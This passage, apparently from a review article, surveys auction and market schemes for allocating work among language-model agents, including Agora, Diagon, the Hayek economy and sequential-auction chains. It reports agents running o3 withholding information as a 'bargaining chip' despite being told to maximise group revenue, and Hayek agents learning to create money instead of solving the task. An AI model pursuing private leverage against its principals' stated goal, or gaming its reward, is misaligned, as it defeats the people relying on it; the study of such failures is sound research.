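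The tools available to the models mattered more than who got each task. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its code, neither of which the market's setup allowed. Someone with a limited budget for improving a group of coding agents would probably do better to start with the tools.

The models also had little at stake, because the operator paid for their computing and used the bids only to assign tasks. In a market with real budgets, an overconfident model might have run out of money and stopped taking work from others.

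### Correcting the bids from outside

If agents misjudge themselves in predictable ways, an organiser can correct their bids before choosing a winner. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) presents such a system for answering difficult questions. A planning model usually breaks the question into steps, and each available model states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do a given step. A separate program, trained on how well models' stated confidence matched their results on public tests, then adjusts each number, using different corrections for different kinds of question. The step goes to the model with the best combination of adjusted confidence and low cost.

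The correction brought the models' confidence much closer to their accuracy. For one model, Grok 4.1, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 2. Zhou and colleagues then compared auctions with and without the correction, using two models on each of five tests. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Better single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
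| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about figures in papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tests, the auction with raw confidence did worse than using the better model for everything. The corrected auction beat the single model on all five, but several of these gains are weaker evidence than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.8 points is about one more correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, half of the 3.8-point gain came from breaking questions into steps. Another 1.2 points came from telling the system whether its earlier answers were right, which an operator often can't do. On SciCode, the gain is almost zero. A simpler method scored 45.4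 there by asking the cheaper model several times and calling the stronger one if the answers disagreed.

SPIQA is the most persuasive case, and the corrected bids were useful there because the two models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the relevant figure (85% against 67%), while Qwen more often reasoned well about what the figure showed. The auction gave Grok 81% of the finding steps and Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly harder ones.

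The system that Zhou and colleagues call an auction works more like a central router that collects each model's stated confidence and discounts it. No money changes hands, and the models gain nothing by winning. An agent that did profit from winning would have a reason to inflate its confidence once it learned of the discount, and a correction fitted to its earlier statements would then be wrong.

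### Learning from experience in a market

People often learn what they are good at by taking on work and sometimes losing money. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (2025) identifies awareness of one's own skills as one of three capabilities that made language-model agents competitive on a simulated freelance platform. This finding alone does not show whether agents gain that awareness by trading.

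In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) created a market called Diagon in which 25 agents from five model families hired each other for 24 rounds. Each agent specialised in one of five fields and kept notes from round to round. Every round, it received two tasks that it had to offer to the others, who submitted sealed bids with a short proposal. The agent offering the task chose a winner, inspected the work and paid between 50% and 100% of the bid. Future partners could see both sides' payment histories. Every six rounds, the poorest agent dropped out and a copy of the richest took its place.

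The agents ended with an average of $166, against $50.50 for similar agents that did all their own tasks. This threefold difference overstates the benefit of trade because, by the formulas in the paper, an agent in the market collected the full reward for its task even if the work it bought failed, whereas an agent working alone earned a reward in proportion to its score. A fairer comparison is the share of tasks done successfully, which was 59.3% in the market and 49.7% without it. That is still an improvement, and it fits the idea that trade moves work to specialists.

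The agents showed little sign of learning to avoid work they couldn't do. Buyers withheld more than 5% of the price in about 42% of transactions, and this rate did not fall over time. In most of these cases, the work really was poor. Buyers reduced payment for only 14% of adequate work.

The market's rules may have discouraged learning. Since a contractor received at least half its bid whatever it delivered, it could profit from a job it expected to fail. The price of an unwanted task also rose until an agent took it. Liu and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict their own success, so experience may have improved their self-knowledge without reducing disputes. A better test would pay agents only for success, as in the two-agent model, and record their predictions in every round.

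Some variations, each run only once, suggest other ways a market can fail to find the best worker. When agents could see which model family a partner belonged to, trade between families fell from 86% to 67% of all trade, so agents made less use of specialists in other families. When tasks were a tenth as large, the cost of deciding whom to hire exceeded the gains from trade, and the market collapsed.

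### When a central router does as well

A router with good records can match a market when new tasks resemble old ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts and come already divided into steps. A simple router that chose models by looking up the most similar earlier question scored 54.1, and the corrected auction scored 54.3, a difference well within the margin of error of several points. Choosing between the two models at random scored 50.4, while the better model alone scored 44.1, so most of the auction's improvement over the better model did not come from bidding.

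Records don't always transfer so well. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same kind of router had 933 earlier problems to learn from but scored 76.7, no better than random choice and below the corrected auction's 93.3. On MMLU-Pro, the router scored 68.3 and the auction 71.9. The auction may have had an unfair advantage on these tests because it also divided the questions into steps.

A router also has to gather its records by giving work to agents it has little data on. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could outsource parts of their work to contractors. Across 240 real tasks, outsourcing cut costs by 20.3% when the agents sometimes tried a contractor at random, but by only 1.9% when they didn't. An auction that relies on reputation has a similar problem, because a new agent has none.

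The case for a market is that agents may have information that a router can't easily get. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that observing the few leading models isn't enough, because even a well-known model's success on a particular task is hard to predict, and because an agent also has tools, instructions and a work history, which may belong to someone other than the buyer. Krishnan gives the example of a research question in a conversation that began three weeks ago and has since branched and been condensed many times. A router would need to process all of that to judge which agent should take the next step, while the agent already doing the work has that context.

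Their own experiment was unlikely to show this advantage, because all six models and the router read the same problem descriptions. The bidders' only private information was their estimates of their own abilities, which were poor. A better test of Hayek's argument would use agents that had each worked on a different part of the software beforehand.

For now, Krishnan advises people who run coding agents not to replace their routing rules with a market. Fradkin and Krishnan expect a combination of the two to work best eventually, with agents submitting bids and the organiser weighing them by the accuracy of each agent's past forecasts. A costly agent that judges itself well could then beat a cheap one that often fails. Fradkin and Krishnan also want developers to train models to predict their own success, a skill that the history cards improved only on average.

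## Auctioning each step of a task

In the markets that Fradkin and Krishnan studied, one agent did the whole task. But many tasks need several agents in turn, and only the last produces something a customer will pay for. If one agent finds documents, another picks out the facts and a third writes the answer, someone has to decide how much of the payment each earned. One solution is to auction the task again after every step. Each agent buys the half-finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent, so earlier agents receive their share of the final reward through the prices later agents pay.

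### The bucket brigade and the Hayek system

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described such a scheme for programs made up of many simple if-then rules. Each rule has a balance called its strength. When several rules fit the current situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. A winner pays its bid to the rules whose output it responded to, and later winners that respond to its own output pay it. Rules that are active when the program earns a reward also share that reward. Each rule is therefore a middleman, and it survives only if it receives at least as much, on average, as it pays.

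The money moves back only one step each time the sequence runs, so a rule ten steps before the reward gains nothing until the sequence has run about ten times. Holland suggested shortening the wait with a general rule that stays active throughout a plan such as going home. The general rule shares in the reward at the end, so the next time the plan runs, it can pay the rule that activated it.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argued that Holland's payments could reward the wrong behaviour because active rules share the reward. A rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action made things worse. In their system, Hayek, one agent at a time buys control of the entire problem. It pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. Everything has an owner,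 all trades are voluntary, and one agent receives exactly what another pays. Under these rules, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the group earns from outside.

The agents in Hayek started as random computer code. Profitable ones produced altered copies of themselves, and the system removed those that lost their starting capital. The economy learned to copy stacks of coloured blocks up to 200 high, while the other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed eight at most. But its success depended on the trading rules. When Baum and Durdanovic picked winners by a random draw that favoured higher bids, the agents never got past six blocks. When the rules let agents create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the problem.

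Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt this kind of economy with language models. Every agent is the same model with a different prompt and a fixed bid. A newcomer's bid is slightly higher than its rivals' bids, which guarantees it one trial, and new agents replace bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent without those limits scored 51.9%. The agents do not pursue profit or choose their bids, and bankruptcy simply removes those that fail to make a profit.

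### How prices carry the reward back

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn what to bid. The winner of each auction earns:

profit = reward for the step + price received from the next agent − price paid for the task

The cost of doing a step counts as a negative reward. Suppose a task has three steps that cost 1, 2 and 1, and the finished result earns 10. We can calculate the task's value at each stage by working backwards from the end.

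| Step | Worth after the step | Cost of the step | Worth before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| First | 7 | 1 | 6 |

If the reward for finishing the task is 10, an agent that can do the last step at a cost of 1 should pay up to 9 for the task. The agent before it can then sell the task for 9, so with a cost of 2 it should pay up to 7. The first agent should pay up to 6, which is also the group's total gain after subtracting costs of 4 from the reward.

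A planner would get the same numbers from dynamic programming, a standard method for choosing a sequence of actions. It works backwards from the end and gives each state this value:

value of a state = the highest available (reward − cost + value of the next state)

In the auction, each agent works out the part in brackets for its own action, using the price it expects from the next agent as the value of the next state. The auction then picks the highest. Suppose a rival can do the first step at a cost of 0.5 instead of 1, but so carelessly that the second step will cost 4 instead of 2. The rival's work will sell for only 5, so it can bid at most 4.5 and loses to the agent that bids 6. Neither agent needs to know the final reward of 10.

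Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid what the task is truly worth to it, and that these bids lead the group to the best sequence of actions. Their proof for a task with a limited number of steps also works backwards from the last step. There, the agents face an ordinary second-price auction, so each does best by bidding honestly. The agents before them can then count on the correct price, which makes honest bidding best for them too. Agents that each maximise their own profit can therefore act exactly as a planner with the group's goal would want.

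### Copies and short-sighted bidders

The second-price rule causes a problem when an agent sells the task to another agent. Suppose one agent can do the last step for 1 and another can do it for 3, so they bid 9 and 7. The first wins and pays 7. But for the value to pass back correctly, the seller must receive the highest bid, 9, so somebody has to supply the missing 2. The winner could also bid 50 and still pay only 7. The seller would then receive 50, and agents earlier in the chain would compete to produce something worth far less. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

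Their solution is to give every agent an exact copy. Both copies bid 9, so the winner pays 9, the seller receives 9 and no subsidy is needed. The copies also discourage overbidding during training. Without them, an agent that values the task at 1 can bid 100 while an agent that values it at 2 bids 0. This is an equilibrium, because the first agent pays nothing and the second would have to pay 100 to win. In the experiments, an agent and its copy shared one bidding network, so if an agent learned to bid 100, its copy would bid about the same and the winner would have to pay about 100.

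The proof also assumes short-sighted agents, which consider only the profit from the current purchase. Suppose an agent has done the second step and can do the last one too. If it bids 50 for its own work, it pays only the second-highest bid but receives 50 as the seller. An agent that considered both transactions together would therefore overbid to profit from the subsidy, while one that considers only the last step gains nothing by bidding above 9.

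Chang and colleagues tested how copies affected bidding on a short line of positions. A "right" agent and a "left" agent bid for each move, and only the far end paid a reward. When sellers received no more than buyers paid, bids fell close to zero without copies, but with copies, money from the far end reached the earlier positions. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, bubbles appeared even with copies, and the "left" agent sometimes outbid the "right" one.

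### Why exact copies are a poor model of a market

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents have exact copies, nobody has a reason to take part. In the three-step chain, the last agent pays 9, spends 1 and receives 10, for a profit of zero. The other two also make nothing, and the whole gain of 6 goes to whoever brought the task to market. An agent's owner would risk computing costs for no expected return. The owner would not create a copy either, because it would compete away the profit.

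This objection applies mainly to open markets, where the agents belong to different people. It matters less in a group with a shared goal. A cooperative agent will work for zero profit if that gets the task done, and someone who owns all the agents can run two of each.

The opposite extreme is a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. If only one agent can do the last step, it can buy the task for almost nothing, although the task is worth 9 to it. The agent that did the second step then cannot recover its cost of 2, so it stops working, and the first agent loses its customer.

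Gemp and colleagues therefore study imperfect competition, in which several agents can do each step but differ in cost or quality. They compare three payment rules. The table shows figures for the last step in the example with honest values of 9 and 7.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Subsidy | If there is only one buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Second-highest bid (7) | Highest bid (9) | 2 | The seller receives 9, all of it subsidy |
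| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid (7) | Second-highest bid (7) | None | The seller receives nothing |
| First-price | Its own bid (just over 7, if it knows its rival's value) | The same amount | None | The seller receives almost nothing |

Without a subsidy, each winner keeps a margin, and the margins add up along the chain. Suppose the runner-up's cost is 2 higher than the best agent's at every step. Under the credit-conserving rule, the task sells for 7 before the last step, 3 before the second and 0 at the start. Each agent profits by 2, and the group's total is still 6, but the person who brought the task gets none of it.

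If the runner-up's cost is 3.5 higher at every step, the prices before the last two steps are 5.5 and 0. The first agent would have to spend 1 on work that sells for nothing. It refuses, and the group misses a gain of 6. A cooperatively motivated agent that knew this would accept the loss of 1. A self-interested subgoal does harm here for much the same reason as in the trades that Endriss and colleagues studied, where agents insisted on a profit from every small deal.

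The second-price rule would keep this chain going, but the platform would have to add 3.5 to each of the two sales between agents. That is a subsidy of 7 for a task worth 6, and the agents would keep it as profit. If everyone belongs to the same organisation, the subsidy only moves credits between internal accounts, but an independent platform would lose money.

### What happens as competitors join

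Gemp and colleagues tested the effect of competition in a simulated translation market. Each agent translated between one pair of languages, and a finished job earned $1. Translating from French to English directly cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02.

With one agent for each language pair, the market collapsed under both rules without a subsidy. Sole buyers offered almost nothing, and the agents that sold to them went bankrupt. These bankruptcies left other agents as the only buyers at earlier stages, and they cut their bids too. Under the second-price rule, the platform had to pay a subsidy of $0.88 for a single sale at the Spanish stage.

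When the researchers added competitors with slightly different costs, value flowed back along the chain and the agents found the cheap route through Spanish. Success in the first-price auction depended on how the agents learned to bid when there were two agents per pair, but all the bidding methods worked when there were four. With more rivals, the runner-up is generally closer to the winner, so less money is lost at each sale. The experiment doesn't show how many rivals a real task would need, or what happens if they collude, for example if two buyers agree to take turns and in effect become a single buyer.

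Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and, in their view, the credit-conserving rule passes too little money back. Under the first-price rule, however, an agent profits only if it bids less than the task is worth. An agent that bids 80% of the value of a task worth 9 pays 7.2 and keeps 1.8 if it wins. A lower bid would bring a larger profit but win less often.

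Because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, each agent has a small separate network that learns from past sales what tasks are worth. The network also learns how far below that value to bid. The method that did best bids a smaller fraction of the value after a win and a larger fraction after a loss. Another method, Thompson sampling, bids a randomly varied estimate of the lowest bid that would win. Even when these estimates are centred on the right amount, half of them are too low, which can break the chain of steps when there are only two bidders.

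PPO, a widely used general-purpose learning method, failed in a different way. It compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition increases, profits fall, so even a winning bid looks worse than average, and the agent learns to bid less when it should bid more.

### How often shading picks the wrong agent

When agents bid less than a task is worth to them, and by different amounts, even a single auction can give the task to an agent that values it less. If the task is worth 9 to an agent that bids 7, and 8 to an agent that bids 7.5, the second agent wins and the group loses 1 unit of value.

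Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, examine how large this loss can be. The price of anarchy in their title is the ratio between total welfare in the worst equilibrium and the highest total possible. For a first-price auction it is about 63%, or 86.5% if the agents' values are statistically independent. Close competition improves the guarantee. If at least two agents always value the task at a fraction α or more of the average top value, the guaranteed share is at least:

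0.632 + 0.368 × α

A rival that always values the task at half the average top value therefore raises the guarantee from 63% to about 82%. The rival must bid near its own value to have a chance of winning, so the strongest bidder can't safely bid much less than that.

Actual losses may be much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models, using records of their answers to more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the highest possible welfare. Routing each type of prompt to the model that was best at that type achieved 89.4%, and using the single best model for everything achieved 78.1%. But the simulation gave each bidder an estimate of its chance of success on each prompt, while the router had only the prompt's type. The auction would do worse if the bidders' estimates were wrong.

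The researchers also compared four-model groups whose best models were about equally good. They looked for bad equilibria, so the losses in the last column are pessimistic.

| Group | Runner-up's value below the winner's | Winner's shading | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar general-purpose models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general-purpose models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
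| Two general-purpose and two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One general-purpose and three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

Adding a second strong competitor to the last group removed most of the loss.

These results are for single auctions, where shading is harmless as long as the right agent wins, because the winner just keeps money that the platform would otherwise have received. In a chain, that money would have gone to the previous worker. If each winner in the three-step example bid half of what the task was worth to it, the last agent would bid 4.5 and the second 1.25. The first agent would have 0.25 left after its own cost of 1. If the task needed an earlier step that also cost 1, nobody would start it, even though finishing it would still gain the group 5.

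Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform can enter its own model in the auction and bid exactly what the task is worth to that model. In a chain, this could protect the agents that sell to a sole specialist, because the specialist would have to outbid the platform. They did not test the idea on chains, and the platform would need a reasonably capable substitute at each vulnerable step.

### Markets of language models against a central agent

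Gemp and colleagues tested the first-price chain on a research task called News Market. They generated 1,000 fictional corporate and scientific scandals, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and divided the documents among four kinds of publisher. Two agents competed to search each publisher's collection, one using narrow queries with exact names and the other using broad queries. Sales agents bid for the right to write the final answer from the documents found so far.

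For comparison, the researchers had a single agent search the same collections and write the answer itself. They ran it with the market's small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and with a larger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made the same comparison on HotpotQA, where each question requires two facts from ten paragraphs. In that market, some agents could each read only one paragraph, and three others competed to write the answer.

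| System | News Market: success | News Market: cost per task | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market, small model | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

On News Market, the agents achieved most of the improvement that the larger model would have brought, at about a tenth of its cost. On HotpotQA, they did no better than a single agent using the same small model and cost eight times as much. In both cases, the platform and the active agents made a profit. These results are for the best bidding method. With PPO, the success rate was only 40.0% on News Market and 58.0% on HotpotQA.

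The markets were also less decentralised than their structure suggests. Before each auction, a central language model scored every agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be at that point. The bidding networks received these scores but not the task itself. In News Market, the scorer's instructions were to give the sales agents 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were available. The central model, rather than the bidding, may therefore have largely determined the order of the steps. Gemp and colleagues do not report a comparison with a system that simply chose the highest-scoring agent, which would have been useful here. The scorer accounted for nearly half the market's cost on News Market and about 94% on HotpotQA.

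Only the bidding networks in these markets were self-interested. The searching agents' prompts described them as working for a "cooperative multi-agent research engine", and the language models did not learn from the profits. This arrangement resembles the one in robot teams, where designers give a trader's subgoal to machines that serve a common purpose. It also means the experiments don't show what language models would do if they pursued profit themselves, for instance whether they would exaggerate the quality of their work to sell it.

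Gemp and colleagues made the closest comparison with central control on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Agents bid to write a solution, check it or improve it, while another agent bid to submit the current answer. Work stopped when the submitter outbid the others, so the group kept reasoning only while some agent valued that more than submitting the answer. The comparison was with a central language model that read the checker's comments and decided whether to continue.

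| Method | Accuracy | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no revision | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always one revision | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always two revisions | 71.80% | 2 |
| Central model decides | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction decides | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction's lead over the central model is statistically significant, though only 2.2 points. But the auction used a network trained on similar problems, while the central model had only a prompt. Training may explain the lead as well as bidding does, so a central controller trained on the same problems would be a fairer comparison. The researchers give no profits for this test, and they measure cost by the number of revisions, which leaves out scoring and checking.

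## Bargaining over information that costs nothing to share

Only one agent at a time can own a half-finished task or an hour of computing time, so a price can help decide which agent should have it. Information is different because an agent can share it and still have it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of language-model agents that could share information freely and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Some agents haggled anyway, and the group that haggled most completed only 17% of the tasks it could have done.

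### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

In the experiment, ten agents running the same language model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company's information comes in 100 pieces, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four randomly chosen pieces. When an agent has all four pieces for a task, it can submit the task for $10,000 and receive a new one.

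On its turn, an agent can request or send pieces of information and submit tasks as often as it likes, at no charge. A public directory lists who holds each piece. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. It can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing. Yadav and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate with the others to do so.

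The best policy is to request every missing piece, send every piece that another agent requests, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes about two rounds, one to ask for the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, because agents sometimes already had what a new task required as copies spread. Yadav and colleagues used that average as the ceiling.

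### Why giving everything away is best

A gave up an hour of compute when it sold one to B, but an agent that sends a copy of information loses nothing, so the group gains whenever the recipient can use it. All ten agents can hold the same information, so no one has to choose between recipients. Charging for a copy can't improve on sharing it freely and may prevent a useful transfer.

Barter would block many requests for information. Suppose each agent starts with ten pieces of information and sends one only in return for a piece it needs. About 42% of opening requests would fail because neither of the two tasks assigned to the agent holding the requested piece requires anything the requester has. Haggling also takes time. If it added one round to every task, the group would finish about 120 tasks instead of 200.

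Each agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, and the group's payoff is the sum of these earnings. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's payoff, but it can raise the group's. A purely self-interested agent therefore has no direct reason to send a piece or to refuse, while a cooperatively motivated agent should always send it. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the "instruction–utility gap". This situation is much easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating doesn't lower the agent's own payoff.

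The paper describes withholding as neutral for the sender, but this is strictly true only of a single transfer. Over 20 rounds, a self-interested agent might get more pieces by helping only those who help back, a strategy that works in some repeated games. However, these agents all had the same instruction to maximise the total, so they shouldn't have needed to bargain for each other's help.

### Who failed to ask, and who failed to send

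Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. They also ran two versions of the game in which a program took over one side of the exchange. With automatic requests, the program requested each missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, and the agents decided whether to send it. With automatic fulfilment, the program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to request pieces and submit tasks. The last three columns of the table show output as a percentage of the ceiling.

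| Model | Tasks completed | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
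| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 completed 194 tasks when fulfilment was automatic, so its agents knew how to ask for information and submit their work. When requests were automatic and the agents had to send the information themselves, they completed only 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, by contrast, sent information readily but were bad at asking for it, and the group did poorly without any sign of rivalry.

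Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automatic requests as a failure of cooperation. In a plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that many models "refused" to help. But an agent could also score badly in this version because it was overwhelmed. The program sent many requests, and for each piece the agent had to write the right recipient, the exact name and the value, while still submitting its own tasks. With automatic requests, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces.

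The results for o3-mini are especially hard to explain by unwillingness alone. In the normal game, it answered 94.6% of requests and completed 103 tasks. When the program took over the asking, it completed only 35 tasks, even though it still answered 76.5% of requests, a higher rate than o3's or GPT-5-mini's. Its agents seem more likely to have been swamped. The data may also be unreliable, because Yadav and colleagues elsewhere give o3-mini's response rate in the normal game as 70.5%.

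### What the agents wrote about bargaining

Every turn, the agents had to explain their strategy in a field called "private thoughts", which the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched the resulting 8,807 entries for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

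Agents running o3 tried to trade information for their own benefit, though nobody had given them this subgoal and, in this game, it could only slow the group down. One called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". An agent running GPT-5-mini proposed a "direct swap". The o3 agents used about 27 market and negotiation terms per 1,000 words, compared with about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, who wrote about answering requests first to build goodwill.

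Yadav and colleagues caution that the reasons models write may rationalise their choices instead of determining them. But they conclude that many of the failures were deliberate, which seems too strong for some of the models. They class o3-mini among the models that failed to cooperate, although only 0.1% of its entries contained the phrases they searched for. Some of the entries also came from runs with quite different results, in which o3-mini completed an average of 27 tasks instead of 103 and DeepSeek-R1 completed 156 instead of 94. For o3, the averages match.

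Some of the haggling may have happened because agents thought they would lose any information they sent. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Yadav and colleagues' standard instructions described sending as a "transfer" and never told the agents that they would keep a copy. An attentive agent could have noticed after its first transfer that the piece was still on its list. But an agent that missed this would have treated information as a scarce resource, for which trading often makes sense. Rerunning the experiment with instructions that say agents keep a copy would show how much of the bargaining was due to this mistake.

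The agents could also see a list of everyone's revenue, with their own entry marked, and they were told that other agents could alter information. Both details may have made the game look more like a contest.

### A bonus, a protocol and less to look at

Yadav and colleagues tried three ways to improve the groups' results. The first was a protocol that spelled out the best policy, which was for agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit as soon as they can. The second was a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece an agent sent. The third was to hide the list of revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier private thoughts. The table shows the number of tasks completed, with the change from the normal game in brackets.

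| Model | Normal game | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2%) | 162.8 (+1%) | 161.8 (+1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+6%) | 125.8 (−5%) | 112.2 (−15%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25%) | 123.0 (+20%) | 133.0 (+29%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 (+78%) | 137.3 (+47%) | 118.0 (+26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99%) | 137.3 (+75%) | 117.1 (+49%) |
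| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 (+21%) | 68.2 (+10%) | 64.4 (+4%) |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+83%) | 100.0 (+191%) | 42.0 (+22%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 (+64%) | 14.2 (+20%) | 25.2 (+114%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but the group still reached only about half the ceiling. If its agents had been holding back information because they saw the game as a market, then their pursuit of private gain had caused the problem. The bonus eased it without changing that motive, by rewarding agents for sending information.

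The improvement probably came only partly from agents being more willing to send information. With the bonus, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and submitted 77% of the tasks that were ready, up from 45%. By these figures, its agents had all the information needed for roughly 77 tasks before the bonus and 129 with it, so about half of the gain came from submitting a larger share of ready tasks. It isn't clear why a reward for sending information would have made agents do that.

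Claude Sonnet 4 already shared well, and its output was 5% lower with the bonus. This difference is well within the variation between runs (the 95% margin was about 25 tasks with the bonus), so it isn't evidence that the bonus does harm when agents already share well.

A task requires four pieces, so a 10% bonus for each could cost the operator up to $4,000 for work worth $10,000. That hardly matters if the money is only an internal score, but it would matter a great deal if the agents had different owners. The bonus also led some agents to send pieces nobody had requested. Yadav and colleagues ignored duplicates so that agents couldn't exploit this, but an operator without such a rule might pay for many useless messages.

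The protocol cost nothing and did better than the bonus for every model except o3. Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols help agents that lack competence and bonuses help those that lack cooperation, but GPT-5-mini, which they put in the uncooperative group, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Since the protocol included an instruction to send information on request, it could have helped with either problem. Someone running a group like this should probably try telling the agents exactly what to do before offering a bonus.

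Developers may also be able to encourage sharing during training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for useful statements and requests in team discussions.

### How much agents should see of each other

With limited visibility, GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled from a very low level, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, though its results again varied widely between runs. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding other agents' revenues reduces rivalry in some models and deprives other models of a useful signal of progress. But they also hid the system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

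Similar experiments support the idea that the effect depends on what the agents are inclined to do. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied which of ten identical agents could see the others' past actions. Seeing more tended to help, or at least do no harm, when the agents' individual behaviour fitted the group's goal. But in a public-goods game, where each agent can benefit from the others' contributions without making its own, the group did best when agents could see none of the others' past actions.

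Knowing more can also make newer models bargain harder. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of agents traded two scarce resources. When GPT-6 Sol's agents learned exactly how much the other side valued each resource, instead of only its order of preference, they made greedier counteroffers, and their gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. But gains for Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, so this effect also varies by model.

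### Are more capable models less cooperative?

Yadav and colleagues pose a question in their paper's title, and their data don't support answering yes. They compared each model's output with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found almost no correlation (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). With only eight models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The striking contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini comes from only one pair of models.

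The ranking of the models was fairly stable when the researchers changed the number of agents or rounds. With 20 agents instead of 10, o3 completed 18% of the possible tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. In a game of 30 rounds, o3 reached 25%, which suggests that its agents partly overcame their early difficulties. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, because it completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, although the possible number had doubled.

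Each group consisted of copies of one model, so we don't know how o3 agents would treat more generous partners, or whether a few agents that haggle would make the others more guarded. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current systems.

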